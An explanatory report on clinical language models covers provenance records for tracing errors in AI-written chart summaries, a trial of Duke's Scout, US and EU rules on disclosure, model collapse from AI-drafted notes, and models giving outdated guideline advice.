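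A Medicare pilot called WISeR shows how far final decisions can differ from the software's output. Companies in the pilot use AI to help decide, before a patient receives a treatment, whether Medicare will pay for it. The AI is closer to a predictive model than a generative one, since its output is a decision. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers therefore overturned more than half of the software's non-approvals. Anyone who saw only the final decisions would have thought the software approved far more requests than it did. The public learned of the difference because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records.

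### Entities, activities and agents

Hospitals do not have to invent a format for these records. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general scheme called PROV in 2013. It has three basic parts:

- An entity is a thing with particular content, such as the second version of an echocardiogram report.
- An activity uses or produces entities. Signing a report is an activity, and so is running a model.
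- An agent is the person, organization or program responsible for an activity.

Standard relations connect the parts. For example, a summary "was generated by" a model run, which "used" version 2 of the report. A corrected report becomes a new entity, so the record still points to the version the model read. Whoever applies PROV chooses the level of detail, and an entity as broad as "the hospital database" is valid but will not help anyone find a wrong number.

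FHIR has a Provenance resource based on PROV. Its target field points to what the activity produced, such as a summary. The entity field lists only the inputs, whereas in PROV the summary is an entity too. The agent field records who or what was responsible, such as a doctor or software, and can point to a separate description of the software that includes its version number. The prompt has no field of its own, so a developer has to save it as a document and list it among the inputs.

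Links in FHIR can specify a version of a record, but they don't have to. A link without a version opens the current report. If that report was corrected after the model summarized it, a doctor checking the summary three weeks later could see the corrected value and wrongly conclude that the model had misread the original report.

In DICOM, the creator of a result can record an algorithm's name, version, settings and maker. A DICOM Segmentation also records whether software, a person or both drew its outline. In a structured report, a finding can link to the measurement it was inferred from. But if a developer stores a drafted paragraph as one text entry, all its sentences share the same links. A doctor would know which scan the paragraph describes, but not which measurement supports a given sentence.

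### Tracing an ejection fraction of 35%

At 7:10 on a Tuesday morning, a model writes a summary giving a patient's ejection fraction as 35%. The number matters because doctors consider an implanted defibrillator for many heart-failure patients at or below 35%. The cardiologist remembers 50%. To find out what happened, the hospital needs these fields:

| Task | Fields to keep |
|---|---|
| Find the source report | Identifiers for the patient, the summary and the heart scan; identifier and version of the report or measurement; exact field or passage behind the sentence; source system; time the software fetched it |
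| Learn whether a newer version replaced it | Status of each version (preliminary, final or corrected); time of issue; link to the version before or after; name of the person who changed the value |
| Find other patients with the same fault | Versions of the data feed, serialization code, model and prompt; export settings, such as average or minimum; an index that lets staff search all summaries by these fields |

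Suppose the link leads to a measurement of 35% that a sonographer entered on Monday, and a physician changed it to 50% in the final report. If the physician signed that report at 9:40 on Tuesday, the model used the only value available at 7:10. The hospital could prevent a repeat by labeling such values as preliminary and replacing the summary once the final report arrives.

If the physician signed on Monday evening, the software failed to use a final value that already existed. The echocardiogram export may have left out the physician's adjusted value, as Taub and colleagues warn. The fault could then affect every patient whose measurements a physician changed.

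The index narrows the search for those patients. If the hospital has produced 3,000 summaries since the export settings last changed, and 400 of them quote an ejection fraction from that feed, a program can compare those 400 numbers with the signed reports. Without the index, staff would have to search all 3,000 summaries and work out which feed supplied each number.

The model may also have written 35% where the source had 50%. The record would then identify every summary from the same model and prompt, but not which ones were wrong, because a language model can copy one number correctly and garble the next. Software could check each number against its linked source, but a sentence such as "heart function has declined" would still need to be checked by a person or another language model.

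### TeMLM and the limits of a complete form

The ejection-fraction record covers a model in use, while *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a package, TeMLM, that documents a model before release. The package combines a datasheet on the training data, a model card on the model's intended use and limits, and a provenance file organized around PROV's entities, activities and agents.

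The provenance file covers eight kinds of event, from extracting the notes to releasing the model. For each extraction, the developer must record the source system, the query, the time and any filters. Each version of the data, code and model gets a hash, a short string calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. An outside auditor can therefore confirm that the released model is the one the developers tested. Hospitals that cannot share patient notes can publish the hashes and summary statistics and keep the detailed logs inside the institution.

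Imanov and colleagues also want developers to calculate how complete the documentation is:

completeness = required fields filled in ÷ all required fields

Imanov and colleagues recommend releasing a model only at 100% completeness. This rule would have stopped an honest developer who did not know where the Kaggle tables came from, but not one who wrote "hospital records from Bangladesh," because the formula counts a false answer as a filled field. They recognize the danger of "transparency theater," documentation that looks thorough but that nobody has verified, and rely on the hashes and event logs to make it harder. But a hash can only show that a file has not changed since the hash was made, not that the patients in the file were real.

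The paper's worked example uses Technetium-I, a collection of 498,000 synthetic notes, and a predictive model that finds identifying details and assigns diagnosis codes. The performance figures are placeholders, which the paper says developers should replace with results from real runs. The example therefore shows what the forms look like, but not whether they would help a hospital find a fault.

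It also contains a small mistake of the kind the package is meant to expose. The same four rates of near-duplicate notes appear in two tables, defined in one as the share of training notes with a close match in the other data and in the second as the share of test notes with such a match. With 348,600 training notes and 74,700 test notes, the two shares are very unlikely to match exactly at all four similarity levels. A completeness score would not catch the mistake, because both tables are filled in.

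### Scout's links from claims to the record

Duke University's Scout, a clinical generative model, searches the patient's record and attaches a citation to each claim in its answer. When a claim comes from a note, the clinician can open an "evidence card" with the relevant passage.

Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout with 20 clinicians and other clinical staff from seven specialties in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. A senior physician in each specialty wrote a realistic task, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion, and chose ten patient charts. Each participant completed five cases with Scout and five with the EHR alone, in random order, for 200 cases in total. Participants did not know the patients and were told to verify Scout's answers.

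Participants averaged 6.03 minutes per case with Scout, 37.6% less than the 9.67 minutes they averaged with the EHR alone, and they rated the work as less demanding. The physicians who had written the tasks scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which tool had produced them. Scout's results scored 0.84 points higher for completeness and 0.20 higher for accuracy, though the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Gao and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to half a point, and they could rule out a loss that large on accuracy, completeness and relevance.

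The trial is good evidence that Scout saves time on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that provenance helps, because nobody used a version of Scout without citations. The search itself may account for the whole benefit. A third group given the same answers without links would have shown whether the citations helped people catch errors or catch them faster. Each specialty also had only one evaluator and two to six participants.

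In a pilot that ran alongside the trial from September 22 to December 31, 2025, 213 users submitted 6,641 queries, more than half of which asked for broad summaries or chart reviews. Users rated only 277 answers, and gave 62.5% of those a 4 or 5 out of 5. People who rate an answer may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so these ratings are weak evidence of the quality of the other 96% of answers.

Gao and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, compare the claims in 70 of Scout's trial answers with the patients' charts. It flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. They then did a much smaller manual check, which is the most useful result for anyone measuring errors. They reviewed all 187 claims for five patients and found that the 170 claims GPT-4.1 had accepted were all supported by the record, but so were 11 of the 17 it had flagged.

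In several cases the judge missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited, apparently because it failed to find the right passage. Reviewers could settle the question by opening the cited passage. For these five patients, the error rate measured by the judge falls from 9.1% (17 of 187) to 3.2% after human review. Stanford's and Epic's error rates shouldn't be reduced by the same proportion, since they used different checkers and five patients are very few. But the result is a good reason to have people review a sample of flagged claims before publishing any such rate.

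Two of the remaining six claims were true but lacked a proper citation. The others included outdated information that a newer document contradicted, and symptoms placed in the wrong category. An outdated claim can still have an accurate citation. In the ejection-fraction example, a link to Monday's measurement would open a real entry that reads 35%, and a hurried doctor could take this as confirmation. An evidence card should therefore also show the entry's status and whether a newer version exists.

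### Recording a mistake is not preventing it

One objection is that provenance helps only after an error has caused harm. Even a perfect record of how 35% got into the summary would not have changed the number, and the patient might already have been referred for a defibrillator.

This is true of a log that nobody opens until something goes wrong, but software can also use the fields before it shows the summary. It can omit a measurement when a newer version exists, or add the word "preliminary" when the physician has not signed. Training data can be checked early too. If a journal had required the source of the Kaggle tables, it could have rejected the papers before any clinic saw them.

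These checks catch only faults that show up in the record. If a nurse labels a blood sample with the wrong patient's name, the result will still list the correct laboratory, time and status, and every link will work. Citations may also make a wrong sentence look more trustworthy. In the Scout trial, participants rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout than with the EHR alone, which is weak evidence against this worry. But they had been told to verify their work and may have been more cautious than a doctor at the end of a shift.

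The other objection is that adding provenance to old systems can be expensive, which Imanov and colleagues acknowledge, though they leave measuring the cost to future work. Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. If a summary contains 60 facts and each fact's link to its source takes one kilobyte, a million summaries need about 60 gigabytes. Saving the model's full input text might take half a kilobyte for every hundred or so tokens, or roughly half a terabyte for a million prompts of 120,000 tokens. A large hospital system can afford that, but it creates another store of sensitive patient data to protect.

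The expensive work is probably in changing the systems that supply the data. Software that fetches a FHIR record already has its identifier and can easily save it. It cannot save a link that the source system never supplied, such as the connection between a number in a PDF and the original measurement. Supplying that link would require changes to the cardiology system, the export or both, and a hospital may depend on several vendors to make them. A sensible first step is to record the source information the summary software already has, then see which faults still can't be traced.

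### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States is about to drop its main federal requirement that vendors disclose how these tools were developed and tested. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified EHR software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive decision-support tool they supply. These include the developer, the funder, the intended use and how the tool was validated. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists descriptions of the training and test data. This disclosure is often called a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

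The rule defines "predictive" broadly. It covers tools that learn from training data and support decisions through a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis," according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A generated chart summary could count as analysis if doctors use it to make decisions. But *Decision support interventions*, guidance from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification program, limits the duty to tools that a vendor supplies as part of a certified product. Epic's summaries might therefore qualify, but ChatEHR and Scout seem to be excluded because hospitals built them for themselves.

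A new rule, HTI-5, removes the source attributes and the related risk-management duty on December 28, 2026. ONC had proposed deleting 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and cut only 14, but it still repealed the model card. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments on the model card opposed the repeal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software.

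ONC is probably right about bedside use, but the objection about purchasing is stronger. A hospital committee needs to know what data a model learned from before it signs a contract, and many decision-support tools do not go through FDA review. After December 28, the committee will have to ask for this information itself and write the answer into the contract. A large health system can probably insist on that more easily than a small rural hospital can.

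The repeal does not affect the ejection-fraction example, because the source attributes describe a product, not its individual outputs. A cardiologist could not learn where the 35% came from by reading even a perfect model card.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Developers must document the origin of their training data, and the system must automatically log events while it runs. Developers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. As of late 2026, these duties do not yet bind medical-device software. The Act set August 2, 2027, as the starting date for medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2, 2028. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of new general-purpose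 models to publish a summary of the training content.

The Act specifies what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but does not require each sentence of a summary to link to a source. A system could plausibly comply by recording only when the model ran and whether it failed. Six months is also a short time to keep logs in cardiology, where a patient may not have another echocardiogram for a year.

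## What happens when AI-written text becomes training data?

If a clinical record doesn't show which sentences a model wrote, a new model trained on it years later can learn the earlier model's mistakes and omissions as if a doctor had observed them. MIMIC-IV ends in 2022, before hospitals widely used language models to write notes, so this problem mainly concerns later research datasets.

### From a draft note to a training set

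AI-written text that ends up in training data often comes from an ambient scribe, software that records a patient's visit and drafts the note. Many clinicians change little of the draft. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) found that physicians at UC Davis changed a median of 9.0% of the AI-written words and signed 14.9% of 960 notes without any edits. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that clinicians in an outpatient trial on Australia's Gold Coast accepted an average of 58% of the scribe's outputs unmodified.

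Light editing does not always mean that a draft was good. The residents at NYU Langone edited AI drafts less but left in more invented content. The UC Davis physicians reviewed 356 drafts and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. Omissions are especially likely to survive editing because there is no wrong sentence for a tired reader to notice.

Once a clinician signs an AI-drafted note, it may look like any other. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how Stanford's emergency department adds a section confirming that the clinician reviewed the AI draft. But *Changes in psychiatric documentation and treatment in primary care*, which used records from two Massachusetts medical centers, had to identify AI-scribed notes by their wording about patient consent. Either method can help a developer exclude whole notes, but neither shows which sentences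 the model wrote. Reading the notes is unlikely to reveal this either. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, which did not test clinical notes, people correctly classified only 19% of texts that ranged from purely human to purely AI-written.

AI-written notes become training data when developers train a model on patient records that contain them. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reports that Epic is building a family of models called Curiosity from anonymized patient records. These models are predictive, so they could learn from AI-written notes but would not add text to the record.

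### How a rare finding disappears

Model collapse is a loss of quality or variety that occurs when generative models train on the output of earlier ones. Chance alone can cause some of it. Suppose a finding occurs in 1% of records and a developer samples 100 of them to train a model. The chance that all 100 lack the finding is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%

Suppose the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, and the next model trains on 100 records that it wrote. If the finding was absent from the first model's training data, it can't come back. If it appeared in one record, it again has a 37% chance of disappearing. Across all possible counts, the chance that the finding has disappeared is 53% after two rounds and more than two-thirds after four. If many hospitals did this separately, the average frequency would stay at 1% because the finding would become too common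 at some of them, but that wouldn't help patients at hospitals whose models had lost it.

With a larger sample of 10,000 records, a finding present in 1% of records would almost never disappear by chance, but a disease that occurs in one record in 10,000 would have the same 37% risk of disappearing.

Real models can lose rare findings much faster because they do not copy frequencies perfectly. Developers often generate text at a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely words even likelier. If a model gives a common finding a probability of 99% and a rare one 1%, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the rare one to 0.14%. If the next model learns that frequency and uses the same temperature, the rare finding's probability falls below 0.01%.

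### Five generations of clinical models

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this process on clinical data in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained generation 0 on real data and each of the next four generations only on the output of the one before. Every generation started from the same pretrained model, so any decline came from the data and not from repeated training of one model.

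| Real data at the start | Model | Measure | Start | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216,307 chest X-ray reports | GPT-2 | Different words | 12,078 | about 200 |
| 790 mixed clinical notes | GPT-2 | Different medical terms | 656 | 222 |
| 9,464 discharge instructions | GPT-2 medium | Actionable instructions per 1,000 words | 7.89 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 glaucoma records | Qwen3-8B | Different words | 11,195 | 37,456 |
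| 9,781 chest X-rays with reports | R2GenGPT | Different words | 8,186 | 94 |
| 5,534 chest X-ray images | Diffusion model | Share showing men | 53% | 70% |

By generation 4, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample of X-ray reports that He and colleagues analyzed. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even a finding that occurs once in a thousand reports would almost certainly appear in a training set of more than 200,000. The generation settings probably contributed, since the researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely words at each step. Different settings might have slowed the loss.

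In the glaucoma records, terms that distinguish the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, even though the vocabulary more than tripled. The new words were largely irrelevant, so a hospital that monitored its model by counting distinct words would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

R2GenGPT, which writes reports from chest X-rays, was trained on the same real images in every generation, and only the reports were synthetic. The share of unique reports still fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, and average detection of five dangerous findings fell from 80% to 8%. Training adjusts such a model to reproduce the reports it is given, so if nearly all of them describe a normal chest, the model can do well in training while ignoring the image.

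False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a dangerous one, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. About 95% of the generation 4 reports described the image as normal, so the 40.3% is probably a share of all reports. If so, the rate among patients who had a dangerous finding would be much higher.

Some of the paper's numbers conflict. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the model reports pneumothorax in 95.2% of images, yet the same percentage of reports supposedly call the image normal. The software may have counted "no pneumothorax" as a positive finding. The paper also gives the decline in its overall safety score as both 55% and 70%. The exact size of the damage is therefore uncertain, but the loss of variety appears in too many of the experiments to be a counting error.

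Two physicians also edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries, four for each of 25 patients, without knowing which model generation had written each one. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% from the next generation and an average of 87.6% from the last two. Quality clearly declined, but the first model was already poor. Physicians at UC Davis changed far less of their scribe's text, but they were editing visit notes rather than discharge summaries, and the two studies measured edits differently.

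### Which mixtures of real data helped

He and colleagues then mixed real reports back into the training data. They used GPT-2 with 5,000 chest X-ray reports per generation and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Perplexity started at about 5.4. After four generations, it was 211.5 with no real data, 8.19 with 25% real data, 6.81 with 50% and 6.21 with 75%.

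Including 25% real data in training reversed most of the increase in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts existing reports. But the model trained on that mixture used only 43 different words in its own reports, fewer than the 62 used by the model trained with no real data. A model can predict existing reports fairly well and still repeat the same few phrases when it generates new ones, and whether rare findings get reported depends on the text it generates.

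A quality filter raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93. It kept the generated reports that most resembled real ones and favored the most unusual real reports, so that rare cases were more likely to stay in the data. For synthetic X-ray images, filtering with 25% real data improved the image-quality score by 40%, bringing it close to the result for 50% real data without a filter. Adding more generated text did not help; perplexity rose to 346.6 when the training set grew to 25,000 generated reports.

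He et al. recommend at least 50–75% real data. This is a reasonable precaution, but the text result comes from one small model that a hospital would be unlikely to choose today. They also didn't test the mixtures on R2GenGPT, so nobody knows how much real data would have prevented the false reassurance.

Some evidence from outside medicine supports filtering. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) combined 32,768 original images with 10,000 generated and 10,000 new real ones. A model trained on 40,000 images selected for variety did better than both the original model and one trained on a random 40,000.

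### What changes if hospitals keep the old records

The most severe results above come from discarding all the real data after generation 0, whereas hospitals keep old notes for years and add new ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that keeping the earlier data makes a large difference. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors increased when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it.

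In a simple linear model, replacing the old training data with model-generated data adds the same amount of error every round, so the total grows without limit. If the generated data is added to the old data instead, round *i* adds error in proportion to 1/*i*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65.

A model can lose rare details even when its average error is limited. In the same paper, image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still showed major differences such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. A model trained on chest X-rays could lose small fractures in the same way.

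Hospitals also keep receiving new patients. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a pool that keeps growing with both real and generated data, without labels to tell them apart. This is closer to a hospital record. They proved that the estimates approach the truth if the following sum, taken over all rounds, grows without limit:

real share of the new batch × new batch's share of all data

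With batches of equal size, the batch in round *t* makes up roughly 1/*t* of all the data so far. If 10% of each batch is real, the new real data's shares of the total add up to about 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no upper limit. Any fixed share of new real data is therefore eventually enough. But the estimate of the average improves more slowly once over half of each batch is generated, and the delay can become very long. The proof is about estimating the average and spread of a bell curve, which is much simpler than preserving thousands of rare diseases in text.

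Other researchers are more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery after collapse as nearly impossible, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model has avoided collapse if its error stays within a limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other, and neither test measures whether it can still report a rare tumor.

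The wording of an AI-drafted visit note comes from a model, but the symptoms come from a new patient, and a clinician can correct the draft. Most of the text-only experiments had no such source of new facts. R2GenGPT had real images and still collapsed, but nobody corrected its reports before the next generation of the model trained on them. Hospital records probably fall somewhere between the data in these experiments and a fully human record, depending on how carefully clinicians edit.

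One proposed safeguard is a protected store of notes written without generative AI, which Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, calls a "Human Vault." Shih acknowledges that it would reduce the amount of training data and could preserve old biases. The vault would also need a steady supply of new human-written notes, which may be hard to find in clinics where most doctors use an AI scribe.

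### How much of the record do models already write?

The available measurements count notes rather than words. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the share of outpatient and emergency visit notes that used an ambient scribe rose from 4.2% in the week before the January 2025 launch to 20.1% in late March (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*). The share was lower across 14 emergency departments in Virginia's Inova system, where 8.6% of 315,242 notes used AI between May 2024 and June 2025 (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*).

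Use is much higher among clinicians who have adopted the tools. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cleveland Clinic clinicians who had used their scribe at least 50 times ran it in 70% of eligible visits, and that the clinic had used it in more than 3.5 million visits overall. Some of the paper's authors work for the scribe's vendor. The 70% also excludes clinicians who had used the scribe less, so it is weak evidence about the clinic's records as a whole.

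None of these percentages measures how much of the text a model wrote, because an AI-assisted note can also contain typed, copied and templated passages. Epic's audit log already sorts every character in a note by origin. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used the log to study notes from an intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. If the log also identified text from an AI scribe, a hospital might be able to calculate the AI-written share and track it over time.

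The same study shows that human records were a flawed standard. In residents' notes, 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates and only 16% was typed or dictated. A manual review of notes from 2022 found that 86% contained at least one error linked to copying. AI scribes might reduce copying, since 9.4% of the AI-assisted notes at Inova contained copied text, compared with 18.3% of the others. But clinicians chose when to use the scribe, so the notes may have differed in other ways.

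### A demonstrated mechanism without a hospital case

Experiments show that model collapse can happen with clinical text and images, and can remove the findings doctors most need to see. Nobody appears to have traced a failure in a working hospital to it. Shih describes the clinical consequences as speculative and not yet observed at scale.

Model collapse is also a poor explanation for the gap between research datasets and hospitals today. A model trained entirely on human-written notes can do worse on its first day in a hospital, before any of its output has entered the record. Collapse would occur only after developers had retrained models on that output. The error rates at Stanford and in Epic's inpatient tool are therefore not evidence of collapse.

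If models do begin to learn errors from AI-written text, ordinary testing could miss the problem. Suppose an AI-drafted report overlooks a small lung nodule and a radiologist signs it. If that report becomes part of the test set, a new model that also overlooks the nodule will be marked correct. Developers can reduce this risk by checking rare findings against evidence the model did not produce, such as a pathology result or a later scan.

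## Why do models fall behind when clinical protocols change?

Model collapse takes several rounds of retraining, but a model that nobody retrains can also fall behind as medicine changes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to missing feedback loops, but a hospital can learn of a new guideline when it is published, without anyone reporting an error. The hospital still has to make the model's text follow the new guideline, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that giving the model the new document is often not enough.

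### What can change

Researchers describe dataset shift with two symbols, x for the data a model receives and y for the correct output:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how common an input is, and P(y | x) is the chance that a particular output is correct for that input.

A change in the patient population alters P(x), the distribution of the model's inputs. Suppose a hospital that treated only adults opens a children's ward. A heart rate of 120 is normal for a one-year-old, but a model whose prompt contains adult reference ranges may describe it as too fast.

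A change in measurement gives the same patient a different x. Suppose a laboratory replaces its test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and reports the same concentration as 0.02 ng/mL in March and 20 ng/L in April. If the serialization code drops the units, the model may write that troponin has risen a thousandfold, which would suggest a heart attack. A new set of diagnosis codes is more likely to cause omissions, as the renamed columns in Boston could. A new scanner can change how bright or sharp the same tissue looks, and a report-drafting model may describe the difference as disease.

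A change in guidelines alters P(y | x), the relationship between a patient's chart and the recommended treatment. The charts look the same as before, so checks on the incoming data won't detect the change. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from thyroid cancer. US guidelines used to make a whole-body scan with radioactive iodine routine, but for invasive tumors that surgeons cannot remove, they now put immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment first. A model that still recommends the scan could delay treatment, even if its explanation is clear and well argued.

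When a supplier updates the model, its output can change overnight even though the patients and the correct answers have not. The same chart and prompt may produce a shorter summary that omits an allergy, or one that states a suspected diagnosis as fact. If the supplier withdraws a version, the hospital has to move its prompts to another model whether or not it is ready. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) notes that a predictive model's decline shows up in accuracy statistics, while a generative model's may appear as less coherent text, which people have to find by reading.

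### The same blood test, two kidney results

Laboratories use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The result, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), is given in milliliters per minute for a standard body size. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease if the eGFR stays below 60 for at least three months. They can also diagnose it at higher values if there are other signs of kidney damage, such as protein in the urine.

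Take a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. The 2009 and 2021 versions of the CKD-EPI equation, a standard formula, give:

2009: 141 × (1.4/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^60 × 1.159 ≈ 63

2021: 142 × (1.4/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^60 ≈ 58

The older equation multiplied only Black patients' results by 1.159, which raised them by 15.9%. The 2021 equation dropped race and adjusted the other numbers. A US task force recommended that all US laboratories adopt it immediately, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. A model that repeats the old reasoning would describe this man's kidney function as above the threshold, but he has chronic kidney disease if his eGFR has been 58 for three months.

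A model that copies the laboratory's current eGFR will avoid this mistake. The risk is greater when the chart contains only the creatinine and the model has to calculate the eGFR. It could use the 2009 equation, or it could apply the old race factor to the new equation's result, which gives 67, a number that neither equation produces.

A summary can mislead even when the model copies every result correctly. Suppose the laboratory switched equations between two tests a few months apart, and the man's creatinine was 1.4 both times. The chart would show 63 and then 58, and the model might write that his kidney function had declined. To prevent this, developers can have the serialization code print the equation's name beside each result, and use the prompt to instruct the model not to compare results from different equations.

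The old equation can also make a patient look sicker than the new one does. A 60-year-old man who is not Black and has a creatinine of 1.3 has an estimated GFR of 59 under the 2009 equation and 63 under the 2021 one. Across the United States, the new equation lowers the estimated number of people with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*.

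The right equation also depends on the country. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests in diabetes, reports that the European laboratory federation still supports the 2009 equation, without the separate values for Black patients. That equation gives the first man an eGFR of 54. Even a model that had thoroughly learned the American update would be wrong in a European hospital that follows this advice.

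*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four commercial models with questions about race-based medicine and found that the models repeated it. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would handle the kidney equation.

### How often models give outdated advice

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of clinical guidelines and turned the differences into 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know." GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.1%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, chose the outdated advice 25.3% of the time.

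Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text because fewer people have had time to cite them. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will be accurate on a guideline just because it was published before the model's training data ended.

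The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate when asked what an earlier guideline had said as they were on current advice. This matters for chart summaries, which often cover many years. A model that applies only the 2026 guideline may classify a prescription that was correct in 2018 as a mistake.

The researchers also asked the models about each year from 2000 to 2026 to see whether they knew when the advice had changed. GPT-5's answers were inconsistent in 78% of cases, and it placed the change at about the right time in only 4%. Judging from the percentages, there were about 55 cases, so the 4% is probably two cases.

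In an earlier test, *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) gave eight models 512 medical questions whose answers had changed between editions of a Cochrane review, a summary of all the good studies on a question. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little. The models had to answer "supported," "refuted" or "not enough information," and they gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time.

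A model that guessed at random would pick the outdated answer a third of the time, so those rates are less alarming than they look. The paper's stronger evidence comes from its larger set of 16,501 questions, where the models' average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues also searched the public training text of one model, OLMo 2, and found more mentions of older reviews than of newer ones.

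*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports a similar pattern in general web text, where models do best on text written close to their training period. It criticizes benchmarks that combine questions from many dates into one score, because good results on old material can hide poor results on new material.

These experiments tested what models remember. A chart summarizer mostly restates what is in the record, so the rates don't measure how many summaries contain outdated advice. The rates are more relevant to a tool that answers a doctor's questions about treatment.

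### Performance does not always decline

Earlier research on predictive models found that decline could be slow. In 2023, Lin Lawrence Guo and colleagues studied foundation models that learn general patterns from coded hospital records. Researchers then use those patterns to predict outcomes such as death or readmission. The team trained the models on records from one group of years and tested them on records from later years. On tasks where performance declined, the area under the curve fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for simpler models that counted the codes in a record.

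ChatEHR, a generative model in use, had a roughly stable rate of unsupported claims between July and the autumn of 2025. But that is a short period, and Stanford's checker compares claims only with the patient's record. If a summary repeated a treatment plan from an old note, the checker would accept it even if the guideline had since changed.

### Why a corrected document may not be enough

Giving a model the current guideline can help a great deal. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization changed its advice on chronic hepatitis B. The researchers wrote five cases for which the 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommended different treatment. Seven physicians judged how well the model's answers agreed with the 2024 guideline, and agreement rose from 51% to 91% when the model had access to it.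 Five cases is a very small sample, but the model could hardly have learned the new advice in training, so the improvement almost certainly came from the document.

A larger experiment found that models can recognize a guideline change and still give a wrong or incomplete recommendation. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 changes, giving them the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases. Its recommendation was clinically correct in 91.6% of cases and included everything important from the revision in 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%.

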